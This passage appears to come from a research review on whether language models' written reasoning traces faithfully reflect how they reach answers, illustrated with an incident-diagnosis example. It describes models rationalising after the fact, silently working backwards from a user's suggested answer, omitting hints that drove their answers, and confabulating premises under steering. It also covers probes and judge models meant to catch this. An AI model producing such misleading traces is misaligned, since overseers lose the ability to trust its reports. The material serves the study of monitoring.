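When the title mentions the database, the answer the model gives before writing any reasoning matches its final answer nine times in ten, so the trace can have changed few of the answers. With the neutral title, the match rate stays low until the third sentence of the trace, where the model compares the time of the errors with the time of the slowdown.

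Lanham and colleagues condense each curve into one number, the area over the curve (AOC), which is the average distance between the curve and 100%. If $p_i$ is the share of matching answers after $i$ of $n$ sentences, and straight lines join the points, then

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(1-p_{i-1})+(1-p_i)}{2}$$

This gives 0.05 for the ticket that names the database and 0.44 for the neutral one. Two of the real tasks had the same scores. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 0.05, and AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, scored 0.44. Inserting mistakes into the trace put the eight tasks in almost the same order as cutting it short.

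A trace with a low score may still be a true account. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be both post-hoc and faithful. For example, an engineer who recognises a fault at once may afterwards explain accurately how she recognised it.

A model can also depend on its steps without benefiting from them. Writing a trace raised accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, by only one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest AOC. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) covers commonsense and analytical questions, where written reasoning often adds little accuracy. Models distilled from reasoning models, meaning they learned from a stronger model's traces, still relied heavily on what they wrote and often changed their initial answers.

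Larger models depended less on the trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, dependence fell as the model grew and as the problems got easier. These were prompted models from 2023, so the exact sizes are out of date. The explanation still matters, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out steps depends less on the steps it writes.

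Cutting traces short remains a standard test. For example, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) measure faithfulness this way in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* Other recent work lets the model continue from the cut instead of requiring an immediate answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the "potential" of a partial trace as the probability that the model succeeds when it continues from there.

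In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to measure the effect of single steps. They sampled 50 continuations from each step of maths solutions by small Qwen3 models and looked for steps that moved the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. One geometry solution contains two similar remarks about a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. On easy question sets, fewer solutions contained a step that passed the 10-point threshold.

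A high probability at the start of such a curve, however, means only that the model does not need this particular trace. The model writes new reasoning in each continuation, so it may still need to write a trace of some kind. Du and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that larger models, and models in reasoning mode, do better because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

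### Edits with one right consequence

When a model reasons in ordinary prose, it is often unclear how editing a sentence should change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then states the total. If the researchers change a two-point item from false to true, the grade should rise by two. Any other grade shows that the model did not follow the edited rubric. The other tasks use yes-or-no questions for checking a claim, queries over a table, and line-by-line records of what a program does.

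The researchers tested 12 models and switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it. They measured how often a model's decision followed from its own rubric or record, and how often it did so both before and after an edit. The second rate was lower by an average of roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks. It was about 7 points lower on the table task, where decisions often didn't follow from the queries even before the edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop, on the programming task. Its answers matched its own record of the program in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after the edit in only 16%. The model probably worked out the output from the code itself rather than from its record.

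A model might also fail because it cannot apply the rule reliably. To test this, Somov and colleagues had models pass the structure to a software tool that applied the rule for them, and in most cases the gap fell below 3 points. They infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. But with the tool, the model no longer makes the decision and only has to copy the structure. On the programming task, the researchers interpret the improvement as a sign that models had been bypassing the record. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does support letting software make any decision that must follow from a checklist.

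Stronger instructions were much less dependable. On grading, telling Qwen3-8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised the share of cases it got right both before and after the edit, from 52% to 63%. On fact-checking, the same instruction lowered that share from 31% to 21%.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so an engineer who fixes a wrong line in a trace shouldn't assume that the model will change its diagnosis to match. The type of edit may not explain the difference, though, because the researchers could make corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those cases were probably harder to begin with.

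Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, measures how far the answer moves. An agent built on GPT-4o answers a question, the framework reverses the logic of its first reasoning step, and the agent writes the remaining steps and the answer again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity $S$ of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$\phi = 1 - S$$

A score near zero means the answer barely changed. Under the framework, this is a violation if the trace contained a strong contradiction. The paper reports violation rates of 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from the claim that humans do not cause climate change, and it still gave almost the same answer as before.

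The ranking agrees with the earlier finding that models depend on their steps more for calculation than for recall. The percentages, however, are not reliable. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but gives its overall rate, 77%, for 30 traces. The separate rates can't come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of 35.

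Khanzadeh also counts every unchanged answer as a failure of the trace. This includes cases where the agent identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer, which Khanzadeh reports happened often and calls "catastrophic for faithfulness". But if the agent writes that the premise is false and explains why, the reader can see from the trace why the answer stayed the same.

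### Ignored, repaired or followed

If someone changes "two minutes before" to "two minutes after" and the model still names the database as the cause, the sentence may have had no influence on the answer. Or the model may have checked the sentence against the log and corrected the mistake, as a careful investigator would. The text may not show such a correction. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes correct errors in their own, unedited reasoning without saying so.

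Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish these cases. They took a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. A judge model then classified each continuation as ignoring the error, explicitly correcting it or following it to a wrong answer.

Among the continuations that did not follow the error, the share that the automated judge classed as ignoring it rather than correcting it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on which of four prompts the judge was given. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other on 97% of it, and they often saw no correction where the judge had marked one. The distinction is therefore real, but an automated count of corrections can be badly wrong.

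The rate at which models followed the error is more reliable, and it was higher on harder tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, it was 3.9% on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on MMLU exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, it ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts". The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because human labellers put the rate at 24% in a random sample where the automated labels gave 44%. They still found a higher rate on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, where it was 15%.

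The result also depends on the kind of edit. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, while false statements in words misled it only 18.6% of the time. A test of a diagnostic model should therefore change the times and component names that the diagnosis relies on, because a vague false remark might not change the answer even if the model depends on the rest of the trace.

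A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer errors: 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.7% on MMLU. Jia and Mu suggest that training in reasoning taught it to check its work. If so, a low score on a step-editing test could reflect careful reasoning, and treating it as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written steps would penalise the better model.

### When the text matters but its meaning may not

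A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but not that it used the text in the sense a reader would take from it. *State over Tokens*, by Mosh Levy and colleagues, describes the trace as computational state and compares the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The words have to be useful to the person writing them, who may do several calculations without recording them or use a private code. An observer could therefore misread the board, even though the person relies on it to solve the problem.

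Their example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones:

$$42 = 1\cdot14 + 1\cdot5 + 2\cdot2 + 5\cdot1 + 14\cdot1$$

A program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. If someone changes the 24 to 25, the program reads 15 instead of 14 and reports 44 instead of 42. The record would therefore pass a test for dependence on its steps, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. Paraphrasing the record would not reveal the added 10 either, because a good paraphrase keeps the numbers.

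This is a thought experiment, and Levy and colleagues do not show that models reason in such codes. They also suggest that models may not, because training on vast amounts of ordinary language could incline them to use words in their ordinary sense.

An experiment with small agents partly supports the ordinary reading. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two Qwen models archive the unlocked log files in a file system and leave the locked ones alone. From time to time the agent was told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now on or off, so it had to work out the current state from the history.

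The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its reasoning for the locked version. When given its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, even though the history showed the file was locked. Replacing the reasoning with dots or with reasoning about a different episode did not give the benefit of real reasoning, so the content of the trace affected the model's decisions here.

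It is harder to say which part of the trace matters. When the researchers changed only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one case. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the trace more than the facts given for it. But editing a finished trace can't show whether a fact shaped the plan, because the plan is already written. To test that, an experimenter has to cut the trace just after the altered fact and let the model write the rest again, as Lanham and colleagues did when they inserted mistakes. In the checkout example, changing the time of the errors while leaving "so the database is at fault" in place would reveal little about how the time had contributed to that conclusion.

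### Tasks that need written steps

In 2025, METR and Scott Emmons's team both argued that traces are most informative when a model cannot do the task without them. Their reasoning is that a single pass through the model allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, so the model has to work through longer calculations in the text.

METR tested this with a variation on the hint test. Its researchers gave models maths problems that the models could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took some working out. The researchers classed a clue as requiring a trace if they estimated that the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less when it could not write any steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, they found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue.

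This result uses a looser standard than most hint tests. A trace passes if it shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it is wrong about where the clue came from. METR gives the example of a trace with correct arithmetic for the clue but a claim that the numbers came to the model in a dream. When the researchers checked only whether the trace acknowledged the clue, models were not reliable even on complex clues. So when a model needs written steps to reach its answer, there is some assurance that those steps will appear in the trace, but much less that the trace will include what prompted them. A checkout trace could contain a full comparison of every timestamp without mentioning that the ticket's title had sent the model to the database.

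The trace may also omit some of the model's reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) warns that selecting cases where the answer changes with the trace does not show that the model used only the trace.

### What kind of task is an incident?

Some incident work seems to need written steps, such as lining up events from several services, tracing how a fault spread and revising a conclusion when something changes. The file-system task is a small version of this. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete files broke the locking rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action.

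When a file was locked after the agent had noted that it was unlocked, an agent relying on its notes moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases. An agent that reasoned afresh still did so in 21. The same thing could happen at the shop if the payment database restarted halfway through the investigation and an earlier finding no longer held. Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small models from one developer, and swapped reasoning redirected only one of them after a lock had changed, so these results are only suggestive for incident diagnosis.

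Other parts of the job need no written steps, such as picking a suspect from the ticket's title or recognising a familiar error message. METR deliberately excluded such shortcuts by replacing multiple-choice questions with problems whose answers were whole numbers, so that a model could not guess the right answer. Diagnosing an incident at a company with twenty services is much closer to answering a multiple-choice question, and past incidents make some options much more likely than others.

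The difficulty of an incident therefore doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on its trace. Proving that the reporting job used up the database's connections may take a long chain of steps, but a model can skip them and simply blame the database. It can still write a long trace when it does this, and the argument from necessity does not rule that out.

An engineer can test for which incidents the model reaches the same answer without writing out its reasoning. She could take past tickets and ask the model for a root cause from the same telemetry, once with reasoning and once without. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the trace to reach it, though it may still have used it. If the answer changes, she could alter a timestamp partway through the trace, delete what follows and let the model continue, to see whether its answer changes. The second test requires the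 raw trace, which commercial products usually withhold, so in practice she would need an open-weight model or the developer's help.

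## What do the network's internals show about when the answer is fixed?

Step-editing tests show whether changing the text of a trace changes the model's answer. Anyone who has the model's weights, the parameters set in training, can also examine its internal activations as it writes. If the activations already reveal the answer before the trace begins, the model did not need the trace to find it.

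### Probes, steering and circuit tracing

A probe is a small classifier that reads something from activations. Suppose the shop's engineer runs an open-weight model on 500 past tickets and saves its activations at the last token before each trace. She averages the activations from runs that went on to blame the database, does the same for all other runs, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{\text{database}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

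The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations for a new ticket line up with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts that the model will blame the database. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random run in which the model blames the database above a random run in which it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

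A good score shows only that the direction goes along with the answer. Steering tests whether it affects the answer, by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations $h$ while the model writes:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$$

If a large enough $\alpha$ changes the model's diagnosis of tickets from a cache fault to a database fault, the direction has some influence on the diagnosis.

Circuit tracing maps how parts of a model influence one another as it produces an answer. In Anthropic's version, researchers train a more readable network to imitate part of the original, then trace how its units affect one another on a single prompt. These units, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept. When the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To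 check this map, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

### Two ways to reach a number

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model said it had carried the one, but it had used two other routes in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model can therefore give a false explanation without concealing anything.

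That explanation came after the answer, but in another case the model wrote its reasoning first. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4, but the circuit showed that it had found 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76.) Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number.

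A step-editing test could easily miss this. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3. The answer would then depend on the written step, but the test wouldn't show that the step itself came from the suggested answer. A diagnosis that began with the ticket's title could pass the test in the same way.

The same model also produced faithful reasoning. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the circuit showed that the model actually did the calculation, and the answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. In a medical example, the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model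 instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

These cases show that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. They also chose examples where they had a clear guess about what they would find. The method does not explain what determines which earlier text the model attends to, so it cannot show why the model used the user's 4. An engineer would most want to understand this step when the suggestion comes from a ticket title.

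### Reading the answer before the first word

Probes are cheaper, so researchers can run them on thousands of questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes like the engineer's for five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them reasoning models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions after a prompt ending "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at that final colon. The researchers also replaced finished traces with dots, or with misleading traces that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

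| Task | Probe's AUC before the trace | Average gain in accuracy from writing a trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | None | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging whether sports statements are plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
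| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model had written anything, and writing a trace hardly improved accuracy. But a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms, so it would be too strong to call the early answer fixed. It is more like a default that the model keeps unless the text leads it to a different answer.

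In the last row, the probe was fairly poor at predicting answers on logical deduction in advance, yet replacing the trace with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers. The models could often reach the same answer without the written steps, so an answer may not depend on the trace even when a probe fails to predict it.

### What happens to the trace when the answer is steered

Cox and colleagues then steered the models away from answers they had got right. One model correctly said no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. With the "yes" direction added, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the statement plausible. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning the model invents a false premise that supports the steered answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the answer didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes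 were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Adding a large vector in any direction to a network's activations can disrupt its reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions would change about half its answers. As a control, Cox and colleagues added random vectors of the same size. The probe's direction always changed more answers than the random ones, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

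The tidy Messi example is not typical. In a random sample of 200 traces behind changed answers, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. It classified only 47 as confabulations, and 40 as having true premises but an answer that didn't follow. When it classified the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. More than half of the traces had both false premises and faulty logic, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

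It is also unclear how steering changed the answer. Cox and colleagues argue from cases like the limes that steering can bypass the written reasoning. In the confabulations, however, steering may have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer, but they did not try it.

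On GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested, the probe performed considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than steering in random directions. They suspect that reasoning models settle more of the answer while writing the trace.

### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the activations, by making the model stop and answer, and by having a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the trace reads as though the question were still open when the activations already favour one option. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

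On MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start and the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, both improved gradually. For R1, the difference between their rates of improvement over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. A probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero on this measure, so a score near zero does not mean that the text reveals everything.

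In one MMLU trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before R1 wrote any of this. In 215 of 522 such traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that.

Another trace shows that a probe can be confident before the answer is settled. R1's task was to predict what a line of Python 3 code would print, and the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 rose to about 90%. At step 38 the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

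Remarks like "wait, let me reconsider" are only modest evidence that a model is reconsidering. In Boppana and colleagues' counts for R1 on MMLU, such remarks made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other traces. This pattern is weaker than the one they report in their summary, where they write that the remarks occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction shifts. The remarks also didn't reliably coincide with those shifts.

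In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open-weight reasoning models answer after each sentence of their traces to find when the answer settled. They used only problems on which reasoning had helped. Typically, one sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% of the way through for GPT-OSS 20B. The model mattered more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasised difficulty. Before that sentence, GPT-OSS 20B often gave a different answer on maths problems, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. After that sentence, the model kept hedging and rechecking, with little effect on the answer.

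To test this, Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the settling point, but in only 61% when they came before it. In the runs with earlier changes, however, the researchers also deleted all the later text, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. The difference may therefore overstate how little the later text can affect the answer.

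### Does the influence of the steps fade?

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as well as the answer itself. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the lead $L$ that the correct answer had over its closest rival with the lead it had after the intact trace:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

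If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means corrupting the reasoning has made the model more confident.

That happened with Gemma 2 9B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. It answered 99% of them correctly but scored −52.5, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B answered all of them correctly and scored 84.3. Someone who read only the models' steps and correct answers would have no reason to think that one model depended on its steps and the other did not.

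Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. Their results are less regular than this suggests, with influence peaking anywhere from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. When the peak is at the last step, there are no later steps whose influence could decline. They also note that a low score for a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

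Ye and colleagues also tested Gemma on a task about closing brackets in the right order. A probe read the number of open brackets from the model's activations with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the answers right. They infer that the model held the right information without using it. The evidence for this is thin, because the probe read activations at the end of steps that had just stated the number in words, and the number of open brackets doesn't reveal which kind to close next. Still, it takes an intervention to show that a model acts on information, because a probe can only show that the information is present.

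### Decisions that form during the trace

On some tasks, there is clear evidence that models form their answers as they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) found that, on multi-step arithmetic, models mostly worked out intermediate and final results after the trace began, and that interfering with the trace changed the answer. The problems were artificial and presumably required written steps, so the result fits the pattern in the table above.

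An agent also has to decide what to do next, such as whether to query another log. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a reasoning model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its trace.

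Other results suggest that the timing depends on the kind of decision. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), researchers tried to detect two errors in Qwen3 models: calling a tool needlessly and failing to call one when it was needed. For Qwen3-4B, detection of needless calls scored 0.083 before the trace and 0.676 at its end, where 1 is perfect. Missed calls were already fairly easy to detect before the trace, with scores of 0.81 to 0.93 across the models. If the same held at the shop, the model might have decided before writing anything not to check the reporting job, while a decision to run a pointless query would form as it wrote the trace.

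Training or prompting a model to reason may also delay its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent. When a model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision immediately, with an AUC of 0.997. When it reasoned first, the decision was hard to read until near the end of the trace, where the AUC reached 0.976.

Most people who read traces cannot run these tests, because commercial providers do not give customers the activations. Findings from an open-weight model are a poor guide to a closed one, because the point at which the answer was fixed varied widely even among the three models that Scalena and colleagues tested.

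### Turning activations into words

Even researchers with access to a model's activations have to interpret them, because they are lists of numbers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that translates activations into words. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. VERITAS applies this method to many layers and to five successive parts of the trace, so that researchers can compare the resulting words with the written trace.

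Wang and colleagues compared pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, to find words that the activations favoured more in the faithful one. These included "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new traces using how strongly the activations favoured such words and how that changed over the trace. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, was 0.749 with one model and 0.737 with another, where guessing would score 0.5. The best rival methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. Results varied widely by dataset, from 0.884 on one set of hint tests to 0.621 on biomedical questions.

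These scores are only as meaningful as the labels. In BonaFide, the dataset of hint tests, every trace ends in the answer that a misleading hint suggested, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In the other four datasets, which come from FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators labelled the traces. They agreed well with one another, but two of the four models that wrote the traces were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outsiders cannot see those models' activations, so for their traces, at least, the experts were judging how the reasoning looked.

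A bigger problem is that VERITAS mostly reads one model's activations as it processes another model's text. Wang and colleagues ran finished traces through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, whose activations cannot contain what the other model computed but left out of its trace. The classifier must therefore be finding patterns in the text that correlate with the labels. On BonaFide, words such as "provided" and "statement" may simply reflect that the trace mentions a hint.

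VERITAS may still be useful for flagging suspicious traces, and its classifier kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy when Wang and colleagues moved it between the FaithCoT-Bench datasets without retraining. To show that it can detect a mismatch between a trace and the computation behind it, they would need to read the activations of the model that wrote the trace, recorded during the writing. They would also need to use questions where changing the input had already shown what influenced the answer.

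## Can a reader or a judge model spot an unfaithful trace?

During an incident, the shop's engineer has one ticket, one trace and one diagnosis from a commercial model, and no time to run any of the tests described so far. If the trace is wrong about what led to the diagnosis, she or a judge model has to detect that from the text.

### Labels for single traces

Testing whether a reader or a judge model can spot unfaithful traces requires traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and general knowledge.

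The experts could not observe how the models had reached their answers, so they looked for signs in the text. They recognised two kinds of unfaithful trace. One kind looks like post-hoc reasoning, for example by discussing only the evidence in favour of its answer. The other has gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps that break the connection between question and answer. Each expert first labelled the traces alone. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and discarded any they could not settle. After these discussions their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show how often two people reading alone would agree.

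| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the correct answers had an unfaithful trace, compared with 52% of the wrong ones. A correct diagnosis is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the trace is faithful.

Some of these labels may be wrong, however. About 58% of the unfaithful traces got that label because their reasoning broke down, but a trace can faithfully record bad reasoning. An unfaithful trace could also be labelled faithful, because coherent reasoning may show no sign of what led to it. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B chose E when it answered an algebra question without a hint. Given a hint towards B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

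### Scoring a detector

Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways to detect the unfaithful traces, and judge models did best in most cases. The judges did worse on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini than on those from the two smaller models. Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations.

This is hard to conclude from F1, the measure they used. F1 combines the share of unfaithful traces that a detector catches with the share of flagged traces that are in fact unfaithful, and it falls when unfaithful traces become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones. If 50 of 100 traces are unfaithful, it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and its F1 is 0.80. If only 10 are unfaithful, it flags 8 correctly and 18 wrongly, and its F1 drops to 0.44, even though its error rates haven't changed. GPT-4o-mini and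 Gemini wrote fewer unfaithful traces, and random guessing also tended to score lower on their traces.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used for probes, doesn't have this problem. Here it is the chance that a random unfaithful trace gets a higher score $s$ than a random faithful one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unfaithful}} > s_{\text{faithful}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{unfaithful}} = s_{\text{faithful}})$$

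If a detector gives three unfaithful traces scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two faithful ones 0.5 and 0.2, it correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful trace, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and anything lower means that the detector tends to score faithful traces above unfaithful ones.

### What the detectors detect

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used AUROC to audit detectors against the FaithCoT-Bench labels. One of them is a step-editing test. It deletes each of the $T$ steps in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer $a$ changes:

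$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \text{trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace without step } i)\right|$$

A high value means that the answer depends on the steps, which is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. Other detectors look only at the text, for example by checking whether the question and the earlier steps support each new step. These are the scores on 633 traces from the two open-weight models:

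| Signal that a trace is unfaithful | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, rates it unfaithful | 0.771 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.697 |
| It has more steps | 0.575 |
| More of its steps lack support | 0.569 |
| Its steps have less support on average | 0.493 |
| Removing steps changes the answer less | 0.349 |

Knowing that the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than checking the support for each step or counting the steps, but it isn't a usable detector because it requires the answer key. The result suggests that a detector can look competent by picking out wrong answers, since 69% of the unfaithful traces in the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues used had wrong answers. In the original paper's table, the share is 52%. The judge did better than this wrong-answer test without seeing the answer key.

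Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 for faithful traces and 0.41 for unfaithful ones, the opposite of what the step-removal test assumes. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in the missing step, while a rationalisation fails without it. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models often recover from corrupted steps. But the human labels, rather than the test, may be wrong.

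To check this, the researchers built a second set of traces that needed no human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, gave the model a hint towards the correct answer, and kept the traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. Step removal again scored below 0.5, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from the choice of problems, because a model can be expected to cope with a missing step on problems it can already solve.

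The most important failure was on wrong answers, where none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance at separating faithful traces from unfaithful ones. Across all 1,303 labelled traces, the judge's AUROC was 0.830 on correct answers but 0.679 on wrong ones. A warning based on the text is least reliable when the diagnosis is wrong, which is when the engineer most needs it.

### Unfamiliar traces

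A detector that works on exam questions may not work on incident tickets. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing types of detector on traces like those used to train them, then on other subjects, models and languages. AUROC fell from 0.77–0.85 to 0.48–0.72. Paraphrasing a trace, which should not affect whether it is faithful, changed the verdict in 29–36% of cases.

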